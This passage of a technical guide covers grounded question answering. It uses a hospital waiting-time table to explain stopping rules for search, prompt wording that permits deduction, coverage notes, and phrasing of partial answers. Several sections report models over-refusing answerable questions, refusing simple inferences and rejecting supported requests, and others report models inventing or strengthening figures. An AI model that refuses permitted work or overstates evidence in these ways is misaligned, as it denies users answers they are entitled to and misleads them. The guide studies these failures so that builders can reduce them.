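Newer models have the same problem. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 multi-step questions that break down at one step. Nine of the ten refused correctly less often when they could search. Depending on the model, search overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of the correct refusals made without it and corrected only 4.2% to 16.9% of the failures. The best score with search was 42.9%. The prompts didn't tell the models they could abstain, and the researchers turned reasoning off, so a well-instructed system might do better.

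### When another search is worth it

Stopping after one search would also be a mistake, because some questions need facts from several places. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) tested Search-R1, the search-trained model that Certify was compared with, on questions that usually require two passages. Accuracy rose from 18.5% with no search to 34.0% with one, 43.0% with two and 46.0% with three, but a fourth search added only one point, bringing it to 47.0%.

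Agents, which are models that decide when to use their tools, can also stop searching too soon on harder research tasks. *SearchAuditor* (2026) compared eight agents, whose median number of tool calls in failed attempts ranged from 5 to 75. Among the agents that searched least, 29% to 33% of failures came from never finding the decisive evidence. Among those that searched most, the share was 16% to 19%, but they more often lost track of possible answers or of the question's conditions.

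Stopping early is particularly risky when many sources repeat the same claim. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested three search agents on questions where pages repeating a secondary claim competed with the primary evidence. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of attempts when there was one such page, but in only 20% to 31% when there were eight, because the repeats filled the top results and the agents stopped searching. If eight news stories quote a provisional figure for North's wait, a system could stop before it finds the final figure in the report. Agents that reached the primary evidence accepted the repeated claim much less often.

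Another search helps mainly when it looks somewhere new. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that useful evidence often turns up early, followed by a long series of searches that find little. Queries that approached the question from a new angle still helped, and the best agents repeated themselves far less.

The system also has to keep the useful passages that later searches find. Many systems merge the results of several searches by favouring passages that appear in more than one list. *DetouR* (2026) found that, with room for only ten passages, this method made the final set less complete after the first few searches. It tends to drop passages that only the latest query found, even though they may be what the search was for. Taking passages from each list in turn avoided the problem.

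### Why models don't stop by themselves

A model may keep searching even after judging its search results useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that could break and start returning paragraphs about other questions. The agents whose judgments were recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they continued until they had used all eight allowed actions.

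Instructions helped only a little. When the prompt stated the limit on actions, the smaller models didn't answer until their last action, and doubling the limit roughly doubled their calls to the broken tool without producing more correct answers. When the prompt told them to stop after five useless results, they followed the rule partly or not at all. But when the surrounding program removed the search option after five useless results in a row, every model answered correctly more often with the broken tool. Those answers had to come from memory when every result was useless, so a system confined to its data should cut off searching in the same way but then abstain.

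Training may be one reason models behave this way. In *EchoSpec*, a small model abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence had been deleted. After 100 steps of training to search, it abstained on between 3% and 14%. Unsuccessful searching can also lead a model away from an answer it already knew. When *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the supporting pages from the search results, every model tested did worse than it had without search.

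Several methods try to decide when to stop searching. *TASR* (2026) stops when the model gives the same answer twice in a row with enough confidence. That saves searches when an answer exists, but a model that replies "10 weeks" for West twice has no more evidence than it had the first time. Luo trained a small judge to decide when Search-R1 had found enough. It saved 3.7% of searches but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and 27 of its 69 early stops came before the model could give the right answer. *HALT* (2026) checks whether the evidence covers every step the question requires. This suits grounded systems better because it doesn't depend on how ready the model seems to answer. But the condition may never be met if a fact is missing from the collection, so the system needs another stopping rule. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) has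 one, ending either with enough evidence or, within a fixed number of rounds, with a recognised failure.

### A stopping rule

Nobody in these studies tested one rule that combines all of this, but their results support the following:

1. After the first search, check each part of the question and name the fact that is missing. If the question is ambiguous, ask the user what they meant. If no document could settle it, abstain without searching further.
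2. Search for that fact with a query that differs from the earlier ones, or in another source. Keep the passages that bear on it and leave out the rest.
3. Answer a part as soon as its evidence is complete.
4. If three different searches haven't found the fact, stop and abstain on that part. The application should count the searches and enforce the limit.

The limit of three searches is a starting point that fits Luo's results and those for o4-mini, but a single lookup in a small report may need fewer and a legal review many more. A builder can set the limit by testing the system on answerable questions, and on the same questions with the answers removed from the data, then raising it only while the extra correct answers are worth the extra invented ones.

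The message the model receives at the end also affects whether it abstains. The refusing search tool that Chandradevan and colleagues tested replaced the passages with a statement that the search had found nothing reliable. When they added a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown", the two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 92.5% of the unanswerable questions, up from 84%. These models abstained on only 29.2% when they instead received the ordinary passages with a low-confidence warning above them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded better to an instruction in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), but still abstained on only 17.3%. With models like these, the application may have to write the abstention itself.

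The system's first search for West's 2024 waiting time returns the rows for North, South and East. It then searches under other names the hospital might use, and after that for a list of hospitals in the region or a note about missing figures. If none of these searches finds the figure, the system can reply: "I searched the authority's reports up to 2024 under several names and found no waiting time for West. It may appear in a later report or under a name I didn't try."

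## Writing instructions that forbid invention and allow deduction

Once the search has stopped, the model has to answer from what it found, and the prompt sets how far it may go beyond the literal text. For the hospital system, the prompt has to let the model do the subtraction for North but not invent a figure for West.

### Why "do not infer" goes wrong

Google warns in its prompting guide for Gemini 3 that the model may apply broad instructions such as "do not infer" or "do not guess" so widely that it fails at basic logic or arithmetic, or doesn't combine facts from different parts of a document. Google's example of a prompt that doesn't work is "What was the profit? Do not infer." If the accounts list revenue and costs but not profit, the model has to infer the profit to answer.

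Google's replacement tells the model to "perform calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text" and not to bring in external information. The instruction now restricts where facts come from but lets the model reason from them. The model can report North's three-week fall because the table lists 12 and 9 weeks, but it can't report 10 weeks for West because that figure has no source.

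This wording leaves two gaps. Interpolating East's missing 2023 wait as 9 weeks is also a calculation based strictly on the text, so a prompt that permits calculation needs a separate line about estimates. "External information" is also vague, because read literally it includes the knowledge that a median is a middle value, which the model needs to interpret the table. The prompt can allow general knowledge for arithmetic and word meanings but bar outside facts about the hospitals.

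The same guide has a much stricter template with the line "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts". It also forbids the model to use its own knowledge or common sense, and requires it to reply that the information is not available unless the exact answer is written in the context. In the hospital system, these rules would rule out the answer about North's fall.

Google offers the template for material that contradicts the real world, such as a premise that crabs are fictional, where the model might fall back on its training. It also suits copying tasks, such as taking the start date from a contract or filling in a form from an invoice, because somebody may later check each entry against the source and any interpretation would count as an error. The wording that permits deduction suits questions, comparisons and summaries, where users expect the system to draw conclusions.

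Even for copying, a builder should drop the template's instruction to regard anything the context doesn't mention as "completely untruthful", which applies the closed-world assumption to every subject. A model that followed this instruction would answer no when asked whether the region has a West hospital. The instruction also contradicts the template's next sentence, which tells the model to reply that the information is not available.

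Google warns that Gemini 3 may drop prohibitions, formatting rules and word limits that appear too early in a complex request, so it recommends putting the source material first, then the task, then the restrictions. Because the model sometimes stops at the first relevant match in a long source, Google also suggests starting the question with a phrase such as "Based on the entire document above". In the hospital report, that phrase might help the model find a note on a later page about how North counts its waits.

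This advice may already be out of date. By 3 December 2026, the guide's web address led to Google's *Get started with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, which introduces how to install the company's software and uses the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples. A builder with a newer model should test whether "do not infer" still causes trouble before relying on the warning, though the wording that permits deduction has no downside either way.

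### What OpenAI advises

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests a narrower ban: "Never fabricate exact figures, line numbers, or external references when you are uncertain." This permits arithmetic, but it depends on the model recognising its own uncertainty, and a model's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on private data. A rule that every figure must come from the table, or from a calculation on the table, applies regardless of the model's confidence, and a reader or a program can check whether the output follows it.

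For ambiguous questions, OpenAI's guide has the model either ask up to three clarifying questions or give two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. "Which hospital is doing best?" could mean the shortest wait in 2024 (East) or the largest fall in waits since 2022 (North). A model with this instruction can give both answers from the table instead of refusing because the question is vague. The guide's sample prompt for web research forbids clarifying questions, so a builder who copies both blocks into one prompt will give the model conflicting rules.

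When the task is to copy data into fixed fields, OpenAI recommends listing the fields and telling the model to enter "null" for any value the source doesn't contain. This discourages invention. The model then scans the source again for values it missed. But "null" would look the same for East's blank cell in 2023 and for West, which has no row. A second field that gives the reason would distinguish the two cases.

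OpenAI also suggests a self-check for legal, financial and other high-risk answers. The model rereads its draft for unstated assumptions, figures not grounded in the context, and overly strong words such as "always", then softens or qualifies them. For the hospital system, the prompt should add that calculated figures count as grounded, or the model may remove North's three weeks. It should also instruct the model to delete unsupported figures rather than soften them, because "probably about 10 weeks" is still an invented number.

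Later guides recommend shorter prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises describing the desired result, the constraints that matter and the available evidence, rather than carrying over every instruction from an older prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* includes a rule that the model should use as few rounds of tool calls as possible without sacrificing correctness, calculations or citations.

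OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66% in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents. OpenAI tells readers to treat these ranges as directional, and answering questions from a table is a different task. The guide also warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make the model ask for permission it doesn't need. Repeating "do not guess" might cause needless refusals in the same way, though OpenAI doesn't report a test of that. OpenAI advises stating each rule once and trimming a working prompt by removing one group of instructions at a time, rerunning the same tests after each change.

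A request for a short answer can also make a model drop a necessary qualification. For example, the table supports "East had the shortest wait of the three hospitals listed", but not "East had the shortest wait". OpenAI recommends telling GPT-5.6 what a short answer must keep, including any material caveat, and to cut introductions and repetition first.

### What a context-only rule costs

None of these guides reports how often its wording prevents an invention or causes a refusal, but *DeclineCraft* reports both in a small comparison of two prompts. The researchers' usual prompt also allows answers from memory, while the other, from a test called RefusalBench, tells the model to answer only from the context. They ran nine configurations of six open models on 243 unanswerable and 299 answerable questions, and supplied only the top search result for each question.

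With the context-only prompt, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the usual prompt, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones.

Many of the extra refusals followed the rule. Only 46% of the answerable questions were supplied with the passage they came from, so a model that followed the rule often had to decline. But this doesn't fully explain the highest refusal rate, 78%. Even if that model declined all of the 54% of questions that lacked their source passage, it must have declined another 24%, which is about half of the questions that came with the right passage. The model with the lowest rate, 33%, must have answered some questions without their source passage, amounting to at least 21% of all the answerable questions, either from memory or because another passage happened to contain the answer.

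A builder who sees refusals rise after adding a context-only rule should therefore first check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. If they don't, the search needs fixing, and a looser prompt would only let the model answer from memory. If they do, the model is over-refusing, and the prompt may be the cause.

Models can also over-refuse under a loose prompt. In one *DeclineCraft* question, a player wants to know which creature would make an attacking cave spider run away. The top passage says that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos". Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, replied that the context did not contain the answer. The prompt didn't forbid or even mention inference, and the model failed to make the simple inference that a cave spider would run away from a creature it is scared of.

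### Missing evidence and wrong evidence

An instruction to abstain can work well when the evidence is missing but badly when the evidence is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, showed this with three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered the same questions with different sets of passages. Some sets supported the right answer, some lacked it, and others included a passage that Setiawan had edited to support a wrong answer. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the edit changed only the singer's name, from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

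The table shows how often the models answered under five approaches, averaged over the models and two question sets.

| Approach | Passages support the right answer | One passage supports a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the context | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Also abstain if the context isn't enough | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 78.5% | 37.8% |
| Abstention rule, plus a comparison with the model's answer from memory | 33.4% | 13.3% |
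| Abstention rule, plus a check for passages that contradict the answer from memory | 54.7% | 14.0% |

When the evidence was missing, models with the abstention rule answered at most 1% of the questions. Most models answered under 4% even without the rule, perhaps because every reply had to begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain". The exception was Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, which answered 26.7% of the missing-evidence questions in one set without the rule and 1.0% with it. It is therefore worth trying a required field for the answer-or-abstain decision alongside a written rule.

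The rule also turned 378 answers to fully supported questions into abstentions. Just over half of those answers had been wrong, but the rest had been correct, a loss of about six correct answers per hundred questions.

Setiawan counts every answer to a question with an edited passage as a failure, which is harsh because the prompt told the models to use only the context, and the context named Anne Archer. Under the abstention rule, 63% of these answers repeated the planted name. The material was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, just as a misprinted row for North would be. An instruction can keep an answer within the data, but it gives the model no way to tell that the data is wrong.

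One way to look for such errors is to compare the answer with the model's memory, but this discards many good answers and works only if the model remembers something relevant. Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of one question set when given no passages, and on that set the comparison only reduced how often it answered misleading questions from 13.6% to 13.0%. The comparison would also help little with a hospital's internal figures. A builder could check those against a second source, which Setiawan leaves to future work. Large models, which the experiment didn't include, may detect more of the edits.

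### Too many rules

Real prompts usually contain more than a rule about evidence. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 983 test cases from queries logged by Chinese enterprise systems, with about eight instructions per query on the model's role, the answer's format and the handling of evidence. In one example, a user wants third-quarter revenue by region in a table, with "Data Unavailable" in place of estimates if the data is incomplete, and both sources cited if two reports disagree. They tested 13 models from 2025 with search results that were noisy, incomplete or contradictory.

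On noisy results, the best model followed 83.8% of the individual instructions but followed all of them in only 26.8% of its answers. Most of that drop is to be expected. A model that follows each of eight independent rules 83.8% of the time will follow all eight about 24% of the time. With four rules, the figure would be 49%. Every added rule about tone or layout gives the model another chance to fail, and models broke the rules about handling evidence most often.

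When the evidence was missing, Claude Opus 4.5 did best but declined only 42.7% of the time, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined 6.6% of the time. Miao and colleagues also compared cases with and without rules about evidence in the prompt. With the rules, all 13 models spotted contradictions between passages significantly more often, but only two declined significantly more often when evidence was missing.

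The two groups contained different questions, so the rules may not explain the whole difference in either result. Only 69 of the missing-evidence cases lacked such rules, which also makes a modest improvement hard to detect. Miao and colleagues' explanation is still plausible, because a contradiction is visible in the text, while noticing a gap requires the model to judge whether the passages are enough and to keep them separate from what it already knows.

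Setiawan's much smaller models almost never answered when evidence was missing. They were given short factual questions and one rule, and had to either answer or abstain, while the larger models in *EnterpriseRAG* had to write whole reports under many rules. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a builder who needs a long, formatted report could reasonably have the model first decide what it can answer and write the report in a second step.

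The rule in the revenue example, "If data is incomplete, state 'Data Unavailable'", is sensible, but its scope is unclear. If one region's figure is missing, the rule could apply to that cell or to the whole table. If the rule is written to apply to each figure separately, the model can still report the regions that the data covers.

### Telling the model what the data covers

A builder can help models that are bad at noticing gaps in data by including a *coverage note*, a short description of what the data includes, omits and can support. The small models in CROWN-QA did far better when the evidence came with a description of its coverage than when they had to infer the coverage from a name.

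Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What the LLM Should Not Say*, tested something close to a coverage note in an assistant for an EEG headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through seven electrodes on the scalp, all towards the back of the head. A general model's training covers a lot about EEG, but not what this headset can record or which analyses its software offers.

The researchers wrote 36 questions and gave each one of four labels:

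- **Supported:** the system can do it. One user asks whether it can describe changes in alpha waves, a common brain rhythm, at the back of the head during a visual task.
- **Conditional:** the system can do part of it, or can do it with a stated limit.
- **Unsupported:** the device, the results or the science rules it out. One user wants to recognise emotions from the front of the head, where the headset has no electrodes.
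- **Not implemented:** it may be possible in principle, but the software has no such function.

Two models, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.6, answered every question at each of four levels of context, giving 288 answers, 72 at each level. The first level was a general prompt about EEG. The second described the device, the third added the software's functions and the meaning of its results, and the fourth also included policies, scientific limits and example cases. In the table, a "possible" request is one labelled supported or conditional. A satisfactory answer has the right label, at least two-thirds of the required facts and none of the false claims on the researchers' list.

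| Context | Right label (of 72) | Possible requests rejected (of 34) | Impossible requests accepted (of 38) | Satisfactory answers (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 42 | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Device | 51 | 12 | 0 | 33 |
| Device and software | 55 | 8 | 1 | 49 |
| Everything | 57 | 6 | 1 | 48 |

Xu and colleagues report that rejection of feasible requests fell from 27.8% with the general prompt to 11.1% with the device and software notes, and to 8.3% with everything. Acceptance of unsupported requests rose from 0 to 1.4%. These percentages yield whole numbers of answers only if they are shares of all 72 answers. As a share of the answers to feasible requests, rejections fell from 59% to 24% and then 18%. With the general prompt, the models accepted no unsupported requests, but they also rejected most of the feasible ones.

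An incomplete description can cause a refusal. In one question, the user wants to leave out trials 3 and 8 from a file of recorded trials without changing the file, which the software allows. With the general prompt, Kimi K2.6 replied that the system had no such function. With the description of the device, it refused again, because the description mentioned only live recording and the model treated this hardware document as a full list of what the software could do. With the software notes, it answered yes. A coverage note should therefore state its own limits as well as those of the data.

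#### Errors on conditional questions

With the full context, the models labelled every supported and every unsupported question correctly. They gave 15 wrong labels, 13 of them among the 16 answers to conditional questions. In seven of those 13, they chose "supported" and omitted the necessary limit. In the other six, they rejected the request, and these were the only requests they still turned down that they could have fulfilled.

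Several of the conditional questions combine something the system can do with something it can't. In one, a user asks whether the headset can measure alpha waves at the back of the head during a listening task, and whether that would count as locating activity in the auditory cortex, the brain area that processes sound. The answer is yes to the first and no to the second, so a single label doesn't work, as with any partly covered question. Splitting the question first would probably help, although Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

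#### Why the longest context wasn't always best

The full context produced two more right labels than the device and software notes, but one fewer satisfactory answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that extra warnings may push a model towards refusal, or that the model may copy the wrong example case. They generated only one answer per question at each level, though, so a difference of one answer in 72 could easily be chance. The extra material didn't help much for its length. Xu and colleagues propose selecting the notes that bear on each question, which makes sense for a large product manual but is unnecessary for a three-row table.

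The headset's maker scored the answers by automatic rules. It also wrote the questions, the correct labels and the notes, so the notes probably fit the questions unusually well. A builder who has to write a coverage note before seeing users' questions would probably gain less.

### A worked prompt for the hospital table

Here is a bad prompt for the hospital table:

> Use ONLY the information in the context. Do not infer, assume or guess. Treat anything the context does not mention as untrue. If the data is incomplete, reply "Data unavailable". Remember: if in doubt, reply "Data unavailable".

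The rules in these instructions resemble those in Google's strict template and the *EnterpriseRAG* example, and each looks prudent by itself. Together they forbid the subtraction for North, lead the model to treat West's absence from the data as a fact about the region, and cause it to withhold the whole answer because of one blank cell. The last sentence of the instructions repeats a rule and adds to the pressure to refuse.

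A better prompt starts with the table, followed by a coverage note. The builder has to check each line of the note before including it. For this example, suppose they have confirmed the following:

| Line of the coverage note | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| This is the complete table of median waits from the health authority's report. | The model can tell that the table has no row for West. If it had only search results, this line would have to say so. |
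| Each figure is the median wait for treatment in weeks, for all patients at that hospital in that year. All three hospitals counted waits in the same way throughout. | The model can subtract and compare figures without mixing two definitions. It also has a reason not to treat a median as the longest wait. |
| The table covers North, South and East from 2022 to 2024. It does not show whether the region has other hospitals. | The model can rank these three, but it has no basis for ranking the region or denying that West exists. |
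| East was open in 2023, but the table gives no figure for that year. | The blank now has one meaning. The model knows that a wait existed, so it can work out that East's wait fell in at least one of the two intervals. |
| The table has no patient numbers, targets or reasons for changes. Other parts of the report may have them. | The first sentence names gaps that users are likely to ask about. The second keeps the model from claiming that the whole report lacks them. |

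An outdated note would itself cause false answers. If the application filters the table or adds a year, its code should update the lines about coverage automatically. For each answer, Xu and colleagues' software records the version of the notes it used and a digital fingerprint of their contents, which makes it possible to trace a wrong answer to an old note.

The user's question comes next, followed by the instructions. This order follows Google's advice and puts the prohibitions towards the end.

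| Instruction | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Answer each part of the question separately, using the table and the coverage note. | A gap in one part doesn't block the others. This addresses the errors on conditional questions. |
| Calculate, compare and draw logical conclusions from the figures. The answer does not have to appear in the table. Show the figures you used. | The model has explicit permission to deduce, and a reader can check its working. |
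| If a missing figure could change the answer, state what is true whatever that figure is. Do not estimate it. | The model can still give a range or a condition. An operator who wants estimates would replace the last sentence with a method and a required label. |
| Make a claim about every hospital, such as "none" or "the shortest", only if the coverage note shows that the table includes them all. Otherwise limit the claim to the hospitals and years listed. | This is the scope rule in everyday words. It also gives the model something useful to say when it can't answer for the whole region. |
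| If the table does not settle a part, say so and name the missing information. Do not say that something does not exist because the table leaves it out. | The first sentence asks for a specific abstention. The second forbids premise denial. |
| Take no facts about hospitals from outside the table and the coverage note. You may use general knowledge for arithmetic and the meanings of words. | The ban covers invented and remembered figures, but the model can still use what it knows about medians. |

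Six instructions are already a lot, going by the arithmetic from *EnterpriseRAG*. A builder whose users never ask about the whole region could drop the instruction about claims covering every hospital, then check that nothing gets worse. For the same reason, there should be few rules about tone and layout.

The next table shows the replies that each prompt calls for if the model follows it literally. Real models will sometimes stray from both.

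| Question | Bad prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How far did North's wait fall from 2022 to 2024? | Data unavailable | Three weeks, from 12 to 9 |
| Was East's wait shorter in 2024 than in 2022? | Data unavailable, because the row has a gap | Yes, 8 weeks compared with 10 |
| What was West's wait in 2024? | Data unavailable | The table has no figure for West |
| Which of the three hospitals had the longest mean wait over the three years? | Data unavailable | South, unless East's 2023 median was above 25 weeks |
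| Did any hospital in the region have a median wait over 20 weeks in 2024? | No | None of the three listed did; the table doesn't show whether there are others |

The most harmful reply the bad prompt produces is probably "No", because a manager who reads it has little reason to look further. A manager who reads "Data unavailable" can still open the report and do the subtraction.

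## Writing an answer to a partly covered question

The manager at the health authority asked how far North's wait fell between 2022 and 2024, why it fell, and which hospital in the region now has the shortest wait. The table contains a full answer only to the first question, and the model has to fit what it can and can't say about all three into a short reply.

### What the reply should contain

The reply should start with what the material answers. If it starts with what is missing, the manager may mistake the whole reply for a refusal and stop reading. This order is common sense rather than a research finding. If the answer is calculated, the reply should also show the figures, as in "three weeks, from 12 to 9", so the manager can check them.

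An answer should describe each gap specifically. The judge in *S2G-RAG* must state the type of missing fact and describe it in a short phrase, and its prompt rules out vague entries such as "need more information". *RefusalBench* (2025) distinguishes a fact that is absent from one that the material gives at the wrong level of detail, such as when a user asks for the average salary and the material gives the salaries of two employees out of fifty. If the manager asks for the longest wait at North, "the table gives only medians" is more useful than "no data available".

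*RefusalBench* also has a category for false premises, which includes both premises that the search results contradict and premises that they don't support, but a reply has to treat these differently. If the results state that a company has no Mars division, the model can correct a user who asks why the division failed. If the results never mention a Mars division, the same correction would be a premise denial. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) recommends presenting an abstention "as an evidence-based refusal, not as proof that no answer exists". The model can therefore write "the table gives no reason for the fall", but not "there is no clear reason for the fall".

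Next, the reply can offer any information in the material that relates to the unanswered part of the question. North's wait fell by one week between 2022 and 2023 and by two weeks between 2023 and 2024. The manager can use these figures to decide which year to look into first, though they don't explain the fall.

Finally, the reply should describe what would fill the gap. The model can also invent a referral, such as "West publishes its waits on its website", so it should name a place to look only if the material or the coverage note mentions it. Xie and colleagues added documents about missing information to their search results. These documents had to list the reasons for the gap and what somebody would need to fill it, and a builder can put both in the coverage note.

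Users are somewhat happier when a system explains a gap in its answer. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, people rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. When the system refused 2 questions out of 18, giving a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused 4 out of 18, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The system gave generic reasons, such as not finding enough relevant information, and refused whole questions rather than parts of them. A specific reason alongside two useful answers might raise satisfaction more. Developers can also train models to give such explanations.

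### Asking the user for the missing fact

Sometimes the user can fill the gap. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of a worker who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system finds the correct rule, that employees qualify after two years of continuous service, and answers yes without asking how long the person has worked there. The worker has been there for fourteen months, so the answer is wrong. Under Baidya's rule, a system should answer if nothing is missing, ask if the user could supply the missing fact, and abstain if no reply from the user would help.

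*PassiveQA* picks one action for the whole question, but the rule also works for each part separately. If the manager had added "and did North meet its target?", the model could calculate the fall, abstain from explaining it, and ask which target the manager meant.

The rule can be hard to apply. A clarifying question makes sense only when the user is likely to know the answer, but in one of Baidya's own training examples, a user asks how an album sold and the model learns to reply by asking the user to specify the album's sales performance.

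The paper is worth reading more for its three-way rule than for the small Mistral model that Baidya trained to choose among the three actions. The model's average score across the three was 55.6%, compared with 35.3% for the best system without this training, though the two were tested on different questions. Its score for asking was only 32.6%. In conversations with several turns, it chose the right action 25.6% of the time, worse than chance, which Baidya attributes to a length limit that cut off the earlier turns. According to the abstract, the trained model reduced invented answers from 42.7% to 33.8%, but in the detailed results the lower figure belongs to an untrained system that followed fixed rules.

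The system's prompt distinguishes between abstaining because the collection doesn't cover the topic and abstaining because it covers the topic but lacks the particular fact. The user should be told which applies. For the hospital table, the first explanation would be "the table has no row for West" and the second "the table includes East but has no figure for 2023". The second kind of gap is easier to miss. When asked for Iceland's GDP, Baidya's system found facts about the country's location and nickname, treated them as sufficient and made up a figure.

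### A disclaimer followed by a figure

Suppose the model replies, "The table has no figure for West, but its wait was probably about 10 weeks." The first half is true, but the second half is still invented, because the disclaimer adds no evidence for the 10-week figure.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scores a hedged claim as a claim, even in a reply like "I don't know, but it usually depends on X." Similarly, *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) does not count "Most likely red" as an abstention.

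Models often answer a question even after mentioning a problem with it. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,600 unanswerable arithmetic questions. Among the wrong replies, the share that mentioned a problem but still gave an answer ranged from 42% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These shares are rough, because the program that detected these mentions was right only about 75% of the time.

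A disclaimer doesn't necessarily make readers discount the figure. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers on AI-generated information did not substantially reduce people's trust in it or how correct they thought it was. One participant had more confidence in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, are more lenient towards hedged numbers. They asked seven models to rate people's pain from 1 to 10 from transcripts of sentences such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks". The speakers had one hand in cold or warm water, but their words carried no information about pain. When the prompt ruled out abstaining, most models that gave a rating reported low confidence in it. De and Pavuluri treat this as hedging and reserve "confident fabrication" for ratings with a stated confidence of at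 least 0.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave such ratings in 53% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 76%, while the other models did so in at most 15%. Some models confidently gave the fragment "10 inches" a pain rating of 10.

The distinction is useful if a program reads the confidence value and discards weak ratings, but it doesn't help a nurse who sees only the number. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's forced ratings were always 1, the lowest possible, which looks like a finding that the patient has almost no pain.

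A labelled estimate that the operator allows, such as the midpoint of 9 weeks for East in 2023, is different because a reader can repeat the calculation. The table has no figures for West to base an estimate on.

### A pilot that scores each part

Mohammadi's November 2026 pilot tests how models handle three-part questions when the material covers only some of the parts. It has five scenarios: the health surcharge for UK visas, the cost of a master's degree, the rights of a student's family, university entry requirements, and using a coding tool to automate job applications. The entry question, for example, is whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the student needs, and whether a 70% average is enough.

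Each scenario comes with six versions of the material. Three cover one part each, one covers the first and second parts, one covers the first and third, and one covers everything. The resulting 30 cases have 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Mohammadi also aimed to build a tempting wrong conclusion into the incomplete versions. One version includes the facts that the student pays the health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care as the student, but not what the payment buys. A careless reader would conclude that care is free for all of them.

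A judge model gives each part one of six verdicts. The examples here come from the hospital table.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Covered, and answered from the material alone | "North's wait fell by three weeks." |
| Answer plus claim | Covered and answered, with an unsupported claim added | "It fell by three weeks, the largest fall in the region." |
| Correct withholding | Not covered, and no claim made | "The table gives no reason for the fall." |
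| Unsupported claim | Not covered, but a claim made | "It fell because North hired more surgeons." |
| Unnecessary withholding | Covered, but not answered | "The table doesn't state the change." |
| Refusal | Declined on safety or policy grounds | "I can't discuss medical matters." |

A claim that goes beyond the retrieved data counts against the model even if it is true. Saying nothing about an uncovered part counts as correct withholding. This is fair for scoring, but in a real reply the user may not know whether the model overlooked the question.

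Mohammadi tested two fairly small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and sampled five replies per case. The default prompt told the model that it was an advisory assistant and gave it the material. A second version added two sentences telling the model to answer only from the material and, if the material didn't cover part of the question, to say so for that part.

| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
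|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts needlessly withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

The default rates reflect how these models behave without guidance, but the models can hold back when instructed to. With the instruction, Llama made roughly 150 fewer unsupported claims and withheld about 15 more answers that the material contained. That is a good tradeoff for most systems. The phrase "for that part" probably helped by keeping the models from refusing a whole question when the material left out only part of the answer.

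### Strengthening

With the instruction, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining failures were *strengthening*, or restating the material as firmer than it is. Mohammadi gives three examples, and two more are in the hospital table.

| Material | Strengthened answer |
|---|---|
| Many job sites prohibit bots | No |
| A lawful basis, such as consent or a contract | You need explicit consent |
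| Most programmes require 6.5 | The score needed is 6.5 |
| North's median wait was 9 weeks | Patients at North wait 9 weeks |
| East had the shortest wait of the three hospitals listed in 2024 | East has the shortest wait |

These answers are hard to catch because they contain the right words and figures. A student with a score of 6.5 might apply to one of the programmes that require a higher score. Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse, since neither word can express "many" or "most".

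The last example also changes the tense. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) counts a change from past to present tense as a broader claim because it extends a finding about one sample to the present. The paper also counts turning a description into a recommendation as a broader claim. "Send patients to East", for example, would go well beyond a table of medians.

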